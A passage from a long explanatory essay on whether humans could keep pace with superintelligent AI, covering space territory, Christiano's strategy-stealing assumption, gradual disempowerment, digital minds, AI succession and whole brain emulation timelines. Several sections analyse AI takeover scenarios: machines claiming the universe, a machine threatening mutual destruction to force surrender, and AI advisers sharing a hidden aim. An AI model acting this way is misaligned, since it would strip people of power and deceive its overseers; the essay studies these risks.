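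Shulman was less sure, and said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that he didn't know whether the attacker or the defender would have the advantage. Distance seems to favour the defender, he said, because it is hard to send as much military equipment to another star as the defender already has there, and anything that arrives at close to the speed of light explodes if it hits a grain of dust. But stars release their energy slowly, so an attacker might use a thousand years of one star's output to capture another, hold it for a billion years, and get back a million times the energy it used. If the defender could use up the star's energy quickly, the attacker would have little to gain.

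Some claims to territory would be safe no matter who had the advantage. In roughly a hundred billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off each cluster of galaxies from the others. Settlers who have already gone further than a rival can ever travel are permanently safe from that rival.

A technological ceiling lets latecomers match the leaders' technology, but they will never have a better weapon or engine with which to take back what the leaders claimed. The ceiling would also protect any territory that the latecomers already owned.

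Latecomers would lose very little from delay alone. Nesov estimates that the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every few years. At one every three years, waiting a thousand years would lose about 330 galaxies out of 4 billion, less than a ten-millionth of the total. Latecomers would lose a significant share only if someone else claimed the galaxies while they waited.

### Generous machines and early agreements

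Nesov thinks the machines are unlikely to choose to leave people a large share. Without a model, he guesses that there is a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that people would strongly object to. In the remaining 77% or so, people live comfortably but are permanently powerless.

This middle outcome covers a wider range of machine attitudes toward people than one commenter suggested when calling it "very fragile". The commenter's reasoning was that machines would let people die out if they cared slightly less about them and would share power if they cared slightly more. But a machine willing to give up a trillionth of the reachable universe would leave people about 400 million stars, and one willing to give up a thousandth would leave them 4 million galaxies, and people would not have anything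 close to an equal say in either case.

Another commenter borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would give up about the same share of its wealth by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight as a billionaire would by giving away a couple of dollars. But billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. Someone replied that people do spend a little on saving endangered species, and that a similar effort by AI would be enough to save humanity.

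Humans might reasonably hope that a superintelligent AI would protect them, but that gives little reason to expect it to help them catch up. Conservationists protect tigers without trying to make them as powerful as people. To help humans catch up, an AI would have to want them to grow more capable, and accept that they might become its rivals.

People might get better terms by negotiating early. Nesov thinks humanity's chance of getting more than a sliver depends on what happens during the transition, while AI still lacks an overwhelming advantage. He suggests this period could last decades. Like humans, the first human-level AIs might not know how to make a superintelligence share their goals, and might therefore delay building one.

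Moravec suggested two kinds of deal for people who wanted to become superintelligent. Only the first would let them grow on their own terms. They would give up their legal status as humans, including their vote, their income and their right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. In the second, which Moravec compared to "Faust soliciting bids for his soul", they would agree with an established superintelligence on how it would absorb them.

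Under a more ambitious agreement, machines could leave part of the universe, perhaps half of the reachable galaxies, unsettled until uploads were ready to use it. By Nesov's estimate, waiting would waste almost nothing. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends keeping a wide range of futures possible during the transition, and making the arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

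Enforcing the agreement is much harder, because once the machines are strong enough to break it, people have to rely on the machines' motives, on law, or on rivalry between machines. Early agreements would therefore help most if they also shaped those motives.

Latecomers who want room to grow should also ask for their allotment as territory rather than income, because copying minds could dilute an income. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman considered a tax on natural resources that paid every mind an equal income. Anyone who could copy minds cheaply would keep making copies to collect more payments, until each payment barely covered the cost of running one more mind. If a thousand people shared the revenue and others then made a million copies, each person's income would fall by a factor of about a thousand. Someone who owned a star outright would still own all of it, however many copies others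 made.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

People might keep a large share without relying on generosity. In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources and equally capable AI could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

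The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Christiano makes a looser version of the argument. An AI that wants to make paperclips and a group that wants people to flourish would both begin by gathering matter and energy, defending what they had, and improving their technology. They would differ only in what they eventually did with those resources. So if people and the AI systems working for them start with 30% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 30% of the influence.

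Copying a strategy preserves a share but doesn't increase it, as when both sides double at the same rate, so people who start with a millionth of the resources end with a millionth. However, they don't have to be superintelligent when the race begins. Their AI systems could claim galaxies on their behalf and hold them until the owners had uploaded and enhanced themselves. The owners could then catch up later because they had never fallen behind in resources.

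The assumption fails if AI that serves people is less capable than AI that serves itself, perhaps because making it safe takes time or limits what it can do. It also fails if the best strategy would kill people. A machine might cover the Earth in factories and solar panels, but people who still need air and food can't safely do the same. People may also want a few centuries to decide what they value, and in a race for the galaxies they would lose ground by waiting.

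Some goals are better suited to winning a race than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to spread and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Somebody who wanted to live in the first galaxy couldn't do the same without destroying it. Locusts would do less damage if territory in space is easier to defend than to seize, since they could then take only what nobody had claimed.

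Caring about everyone's survival can also be a weakness. One critic of Christiano's argument showed this with a game. Suppose a woman values winning at 3, a machine's victory at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. The machine values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The woman moves first. She can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If she passes, the machine has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

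The machine would press the button, since 60% of 3 is 1.8 and 50% of 3 is 1.5. The woman can therefore expect 1.2 (60% of 2) if she passes and 1.8 if she presses the button herself. Surrender gives her 2 for certain, so she surrenders, even though she has the same options as the machine and moves first. If she valued the machine's victory at only 1, she would press the button. Latecomers could lose their share to such threats if they would rather have machines inherit the universe than have no one inherit it.

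### Taking the long way without superintelligent AI

Latecomers would have much less to worry about if nobody got far ahead of them. Nesov favours a lasting pause on building AI that could replace people. He suggests humanity might be ready to start an intelligence explosion in as little as a thousand years, with nearly all the galaxies still available.

Soares considered a more extreme case, in which people never develop advanced AI or greatly raise their own intelligence. He didn't think this could really happen, but used it as a comparison with a future that had superintelligent help. He thought an absurdly large number of minds like ours, working together in just the right way and very slowly, could do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would do. Bensinger took this to include uploads, as long as nobody drastically improved the quality of their reasoning.

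Soares's rough odds gave an 82% chance of a future at least as good as filling the reachable universe with flourishing human civilisations, assuming no aliens interfered. He still thought giving up superintelligence forever would be a terrible mistake, because the result would probably be orders of magnitude worse than what a superintelligence with good aims could achieve.

He also thought there was an 80% chance that aliens, or AI they had built, would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence. He called his figures unstable and off-the-cuff.

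One critic in the discussion thought he had reached this conclusion too quickly. Hanson has estimated that humans won't meet aliens for about 500 million years. The critic counted ten thousand generations in even one million years, and argued that if each were a few IQ points smarter than the last, people could surely reach the limits of technology in time. At three points a generation, they would gain 30,000 points. IQ scales are designed to compare people with each other, so that number is meaningless as a score, but even a tiny fraction of such an improvement would produce minds very unlike ours.

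Bensinger answered that Soares's scenario rules out such improvements. Without them, people might fly their warships by hand or with crude AI, against a superintelligence that could direct any number of tiny machines at once. He agreed with the critic that humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting 500 years, but he opposed never building superintelligence.

The same critic worried that whoever happened to be in the right place might seize power and ruin the future for everyone else. Bensinger replied that a hundredth of one galaxy would be more than enough to satisfy the selfish wishes of everyone alive. That reply doesn't address the risk of a ruler who wants obedience more than wealth.

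A long pause would give such rulers many opportunities. Shulman gave the example of a democracy in which one election in fifty produces a dictator, who then programs AI police to keep the regime in power forever. With an election every four years, a thousand-year pause would include 250 elections, and the chance that none of them produced a dictator would be less than 1%. For a 90% chance of avoiding dictatorship, the risk at each election would have to be no more than about one in 2,400.

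## The case that humans could live well without parity

Some people think parity is the wrong goal. A retired bus driver can live well among surgeons, engineers and fund managers whose jobs he could never do, because he has a pension, legal rights and a doctor he trusts. If far abler minds ran the world, people might live similarly as its owners, citizens or wards.

### Owners, citizens and wards

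Owners would live on income from capital, which includes the machines, land and companies that produce things, and that income could be very large. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimates that people could collect about a million watts of solar power on Earth per person. A brain runs on 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could do the thinking of 50,000 people for each of us. At $100 an hour, that much thinking around the clock would cost about $44 billion a year per person. The price would collapse once everyone had so much labour, but people could still use it.

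Shulman doubts that many people would go on earning wages, even as nannies, whom some expect parents to keep hiring. He thinks robots would be much better at the job, and points out that if incomes were roughly equal, parents would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of human care.

Humans would rely on the law for protection. Hanson has argued since 2009 that it matters more whether machines obey the law than whether they share our values. Young people rarely rob retirees, although they easily could, because the same laws protect the young from each other. Machines that relied on contract and property law among themselves might leave human property alone for the same reason. The law would protect humans less well if machines could treat them as a separate class. American courts, for example, enforced settlers' contracts with one another while the government took Native Americans'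 land.

Humans without parity would depend on more capable minds to act faithfully for them. In a second interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discusses how trustworthy AI advisers could transform government and how they might have helped the world avoid COVID-19. A voter couldn't follow all of a superhuman adviser's reasoning, but she could check its past forecasts or ask advisers from rival parties to look for mistakes in each other's advice. These checks would fail if all the advisers shared a hidden aim.

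With faithful machines in charge, people might have nothing left they needed to do. Bostrom explores this in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. Paid work would go first, but machines could also remove the point of much of today's leisure. Few people would jog for their health if a pill kept them just as fit. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, because people would have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and ties to other people. Goals people set themselves can rule out shortcuts, as golf rules out carrying the ball to the hole by hand.

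This partly answers Chalmers's worry that living among much more capable minds would make our lives less significant. It is a weaker answer for people who want to be useful, such as a doctor who enjoys medicine mainly because patients need her.

### Getting richer on a shrinking share

Suppose a woman owns $100,000 of shares, which double in real value every four years, while the world's total wealth doubles every two. After t years, her share of the total has changed by a factor of:

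2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/2) = 2^(−t/4)

She keeps getting richer as her share falls towards zero. After 20 years she has $3.2 million and 1/32 of her original share. After 80 years she has about $105 billion and a millionth of her original share.

Land is the exception. If its price rises as fast as total wealth, after 20 years she could buy 32 times as many manufactured goods as before, but only 1/32 as much land.

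### Who would own the new wealth

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks human owners would probably fall behind like this even if they owned everything at the start and nobody broke the law. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and dominated politics, yet lost their leading position within 100 to 200 years. Most of the new wealth came from factories, mines and railways that other people owned. Aristocrats couldn't easily have bought a share of every new business, since many began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their own profits.

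If the original owners lose just 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they keep about 37% after a hundred rounds. If they lose half each time, they keep less than 0.1% after ten. Millidge thinks today's owners probably capture less than half of new wealth, and faster growth would fit more rounds into each year. Owners might also have little control over their companies, because managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do.

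The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect rich people to be the winners because they think nearly all income will go to owners of capital once machines can do all the work. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and a cheap house is no use for making robots or computers. Rich investors can also buy into promising companies before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

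In the past, when rich people saved more, they paid for more machines that workers had to run, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Trammell and Patel think full automation would end that correction, so whoever saved the most would pull further and further ahead. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, since investors would no longer need their workers. Trammell and Patel see a steeply progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

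Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more optimistic about humans as a whole. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that AI could invest people's money for them, much as venture capitalists do now. If machines earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If machines did earn wages, cheap copying would probably push those wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left.

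If machines can't own things, they can't take a share of the wealth from anyone, so the newcomers in Millidge's argument would all be human, such as the founders of new companies. Millidge wants to prevent AI systems from forming populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. That would keep the wealth with humans, though not necessarily with many of them. One reply to Davidson pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, however good their AI adviser was.

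Governments could spread the wealth by giving everyone some capital, or by taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that the two can produce the same incomes. But for incomes to stay the same, the basic income has to rise as fast as income from capital, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a slower rise. If the basic income doubled every four years while capital income doubled every two, everyone who lived on it would be in the same position as the woman with the shares, and would also depend on the government to keep paying.

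### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep serving people they no longer needed. They think institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks a coup, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI police and armies would remove both checks. Governments funded by oil revenue already show part of the problem, since they can buy the loyalty of elites and give less attention to everyone else.

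Culture has had similar limits. Ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, but AI could keep spreading an ideology that no longer did people any good. In a milder scenario, human culture flourishes but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states they live in.

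Efforts to fix one institution could make people more dependent on another. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, it gains power over its citizens at a time when they are losing influence over it. Competition also discourages restraint, because a company that insists on careful human oversight may lose to one that doesn't.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way. He can't see how it would happen to the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, provided their AI obeys them and tells them the truth. The AI would warn them in time, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. On culture, he argues that people with money still decide what sells, and that people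 who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, so others will avoid copying them.

Kulveit answered that whoever produces culture also shapes what people want. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but influence some of the most powerful people in the United States.

He also doubted that formal power would remain real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Government AI that served the state as an institution might leave officials with nothing to do but sign its decisions. If it served one person, such as the president, it would make that person a dictator. A commenter objected that Britain's kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, which gave his successors good reason to be more careful.

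Most people would have about as little power under a few dozen human rulers as under machines. But they could fare much better under human rulers, who need a planet they can live on. Shulman notes that a large enough machine economy would give off enough waste heat to make Earth uninhabitable. Even selfish human rulers would want to move industry into space before that happened, but machines might not care.

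People could also resist disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, as if nobody would notice and organise against it. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. However, protest is most effective while employers and armies still need people, which counts against Davidson's suggestion that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait until the problems appear.

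People could let machines make decisions without losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Shareholders let a chief executive run their company, but they can dismiss her. Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right, but people would be much safer if they could still take back control after machines had become far more capable than humans.

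### What could stop competition from deciding

A country that keeps its people comfortable may grow more slowly than one that doesn't, because it can't, for instance, cover its towns and parks with solar panels. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this happened with farming. Early farmers were sicker and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over it.

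Assadi identifies three conditions that might each prevent this. A world government could ban profitable but harmful practices. Strong coordination could let separate states agree to the same limits. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a country could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

No government has ever ruled the world, and one that did might not last. Coordination has a better record. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries also limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

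Machines that enforce treaties might help, but each side would have to trust them. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate to experts but let a country pass off fakes as real warheads. The winning program accepted objects as warheads even if they contained only a tiny amount of nuclear material.

Assadi's suggested example of strong defence is the Andaman Islanders, who could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance in outer space might one day protect people in the same way.

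He uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If these are 60%, 60% and 50%, the chance is at least 18%, assuming humanity doesn't go extinct or lose power to rogue AI first. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The figures are only an illustration, since Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

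An evolutionary future could still be good. Competition did much to shape today's world, which has many good things. Countries also keep plenty of expensive policies, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power, without their rivals overrunning them. But Assadi warns that this freedom may be temporary. At present, technology changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to drive out the rest, and most people have much more than they need to survive. If growth stopped, competition would have unlimited time to eliminate whatever was unprofitable, which might include supporting humans.

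### Digital minds' claims to resources

Humans might also face a moral challenge to their share of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some digital minds, which they call "super-beneficiaries", could get far more well-being than any human from the same resources. Such a mind might live in a virtual world that takes few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than a person, and feel more pleasure and less pain than our evolved brains allow. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

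Treating digital minds and humans equally could be disastrous for humans. An equal basic income would shrink as companies made more copies of digital minds, as with the tax on natural resources that Shulman considered. A digital mind might live comfortably on a payment that would leave a human to starve. One vote per mind would also give digital minds control of the budget.

Humans could insist on special treatment, just as countries already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments for special treatment to justify racial oppression, and ask what rules we would accept for ourselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside enough money for each child. Governments could fairly apply such rules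 to digital minds. Someone who made copies of herself might have to share her vote with them.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could do very well too, because if total wealth grew ten-million-fold, their 0.01% would be a thousand times today's total wealth.

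This bargain would be much harder to keep once digital minds vastly outnumbered people. One approach is to create mostly minds that want to uphold it. But Shulman and Bostrom recognise that designing a digital mind to agree raises the same concern as altering a child's genes to make the child loyal, which many people would object to.

### Successors instead of humans

A strict utilitarian would also give away the last 0.01% of resources, and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, but some people think it would be no great loss if worthy successors replaced us.

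Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training that AI companies now use, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it. Every generation gives way to another that shares only some of its values. If our successors were wiser, kinder and happier than we are, it is hard to see why the future would be worse just because they were machines.

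People can support succession without wanting anyone to die for it. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He objects to AI taking power by force, but thinks a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral. He expects the economy to become so rich that dividends, welfare, charity and relatives could easily support everyone.

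Critics point out that a legal transfer could still ruin people. Machines might buy up farmland and water rights until many people couldn't afford to eat. Barnett agrees that this would be bad but thinks it is unlikely, because there would be so much wealth to go round.

The successors might also be unworthy. Assadi mentions a scenario of Bostrom's in which digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. They might go on building and trading across the galaxy without being able to enjoy any of it. If they still talked about their feelings, people might not realise what had happened, and after the last human died no one would be left to put it right.

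The comparison with children also has limits, since children can usually have good lives without their parents dying first. Under Shulman and Bostrom's division, successors could have almost everything while humans lived on in great comfort. If worthy successors existed, we would therefore have a strong reason to share the future with them, but only a weak reason to give up our own place in it.

Barnett argues for speeding up AI mainly for the sake of people alive today, because he expects it to produce medical advances that save billions of lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million more deaths, or 7.5% of the world's population. The delay would have to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by at least 7.5 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. Anyone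 who also cares about future generations of humans would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

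## When uploading could arrive, compared with superintelligence

People who want to match far more capable minds, and not just live comfortably beside them, will probably need to be uploaded. The later uploading arrives, the further behind they are likely to start.

To upload someone, scientists would have to find out which of her neurons connect to which, and how strongly. They would also have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. A 2026 memo on LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calls the first task scanning and the second functionalization. Scientists would need both, because they couldn't run her brain from a scan alone, and the rules alone would only let them run a brain that wasn't hers. The memo's author, who posts as djbinder, has a PhD in physics and has worked on biosecurity for the funder Open Philanthropy.

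A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. djbinder allows roughly 100 bits per synapse, so the whole wiring diagram would take up about 2 petabytes, or a hundred large hard drives. Scientists would have to extract it from microscope images that take up about 500,000 times as much space.

### From a dead brain to a running model

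Technicians first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals. They then need to image it at a resolution of about 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) to see single synapses.

One way to scan a brain is to cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. By djbinder's figures, 20 of the best microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

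The other way is to make the brain bigger. In expansion microscopy, technicians fill the tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells it to 16 to 24 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can then see the synapses, and fluorescent dyes can show which proteins they contain, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. But a standard microscope images only about 1.3 cubic millimetres of brain a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A newer type of microscope works 56 times faster but isn't yet sharp enough. If engineers could fix that, djbinder thinks a scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion, but nobody has yet demonstrated the necessary combination of speed and sharpness.

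Software then traces each neuron from image to image. It sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to correct the mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that the corrections take 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly's neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse's, which is larger and has many more branches. At 40 hours each, correcting a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million years of full-time work. A Google program called PATHFINDER cuts the human work about 80-fold. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make the tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that it shows up in a distinct colour. Many researchers expect that the corrections will soon need hardly any people.

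These advances have lowered the estimates for mapping a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected a complete mouse connectome (a map of the connections between neurons) to take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

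The first connectome, of a tiny worm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent work on zebrafish larvae at about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in about 40 years, and it would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to one cent, for a human connectome to cost about a billion dollars.

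The last step is to turn the map into a model. Each digital neuron is a set of equations with at least hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing. Scientists set these numbers by comparing the model with recordings from living brains, but they can record only a small part of a large brain at once. The best optical methods measure the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse roughly 20 times a second. If the number of neurons recorded doubled every seven years, as it has with electrical recordings, it would take about 115 years to reach the 86 billion in a human brain.

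Maps of the brain's wiring will improve much faster than recordings of its activity, because technicians can divide a dead brain among thousands of microscopes. Scientists may therefore map all the wiring in a mammal's brain long before they can record all of its activity.

### Progress from worm to human

By Schons's and djbinder's accounts, together with this year's fly work, the field has got roughly this far:

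| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Basic crawling, no learning |
| Zebrafish larva | At least 70,000 | Imaged, proofreading under way | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Feeding and grooming in a virtual body, no learning |
| Mouse | 70 million | None | Parts of the brain |
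| Human | 86 billion | None | Full number of neurons, guessed wiring |

Nobody has emulated the worm, even though its wiring has been available for forty years, partly because how strongly each neuron responds can't be read from the wiring. The neurons are also hard to record. As the worm crawls, its head swings from side to side and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that can't move, and less than a third in one that can.

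Research on zebrafish larvae may therefore produce a good emulation sooner. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to a series of tasks, then scanned its brain. This let them compare wiring and activity in the same individual, which very few datasets allow. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

Fly researchers have the most complete neural maps. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to scan the 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and proofreading took about 44 person-years, or around half an hour per neuron. Scanning a human brain at the same pace would take about 110 million microscope-years.

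The map let researchers compare male and female fly brains synapse by synapse for the first time, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of its neurons to known types in earlier maps, so researchers can often fill gaps in the data on one fly with data from another. Filling gaps this way would be less useful for an upload, because a person's memories presumably lie in details that differ from brain to brain. The fly map still has gaps, with a proofread neuron identified at both ends of only about 40% of its connections.

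In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly with a brain model based on an earlier connectome. A co-founder's announcement led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest.

The model has about 140,000 simple neurons. Each one adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends the virtual body's sensory input to the brain, works out which neurons fire, and uses a few of them to control the body. The fly follows taste cues towards virtual banana, stops to brush dust off its antennae, and then eats.

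But the brain only steers separate software that moves the legs. Eon's engineers adapted that software, which was trained to imitate a walking fly, from earlier work. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, whereas Eon uses a handful, and its engineers chose manually how much each should affect the body. What the virtual fly sees barely affects what it does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are "largely missing", so it would respond to sugar in much the same way however much it had eaten.

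Newer maps that include the nerve cord might replace some of the borrowed walking software. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes one published in *Nature* in June 2026. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) simulates such a map without training it first.

For mammals, data is a much greater obstacle than computing power. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, and cites an earlier simulation of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, each with only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses, on 14,000 graphics chips, the processors that also run most AI. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. A bigger computer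 would have run it faster, but the team would still have had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's own brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells.

### Why a map of the wiring isn't enough

Two synapses can look the same under a microscope but behave differently, because they contain different proteins or because the neurons around them are in a different state. Recordings of neural activity aren't enough to identify these differences either, since many combinations of synapse and neuron properties can produce the same activity. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training software to predict how a piece of tissue will behave from detailed images of its structure and molecules. The software would learn from samples that researchers had first tested alive and then imaged.

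Such paired data doesn't yet exist in nearly the amount or detail they need. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and measure the signals coming out. They say that if the method fails even there, the programme fails. For now, modellers sometimes choose the missing numbers to make the model perform a particular task, as in the model of fly vision that Eon used. Those numbers may be wrong for any other task.

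A brain model whose connections never changed would fall well short of a person, even if it responded perfectly from moment to moment. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use, others change over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. Most models include only the fastest of these changes. djbinder thinks a human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could answer a question but wouldn't remember the exchange later.

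Today's language models also run with fixed connection strengths, but they take a transcript of the conversation so far as input. A brain has no transcript, so it has to store what happened by changing itself. An upload who couldn't do this would also be unlikely to catch up with superintelligence, because she could never learn anything new.

The rules of long-term change are the hardest part because nobody can observe the changes in enough detail. To see how a synapse changes over a day, researchers would need to image it twice in a living brain. The methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so they provide only one image. Neurons in a dish are easier to study, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

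Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment working seems fairly robust. Learning and mood are more delicate. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair new memories, and a night without sleep disrupts the storage of old ones. An upload with slightly wrong rules might therefore start out as the right person and gradually turn into someone else, much as if she took a drug every day. djbinder thinks the result might be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

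Scientists could work out the rules by growing neurons, stimulating them, and then killing them at different times to see what had changed. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many they would need. They could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it shows every step of the change, not just the end. Either way, most of this money should need to be spent only once, because people probably differ far more in their wiring than in the rules that change it.

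### Forecasts without advanced AI

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva within three to eight years. If that works, he guesses the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the 2090s.

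Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation wouldn't be an upload, and he regards transferring a whole identity as a further, more speculative step.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064, from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Much has improved since 2008, but 2064 is still near the middle of Schons's range.

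*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is more hopeful, and says a simplified model of the whole mouse brain is feasible within five years and one based on a primate's connectome within ten. However, the main American programme for mapping the mouse brain aims to scan only about a thirtieth of it by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for the rest by 2033. A mouse model in 2031 would probably have to be built without a complete map, unless the newer methods produce one sooner.

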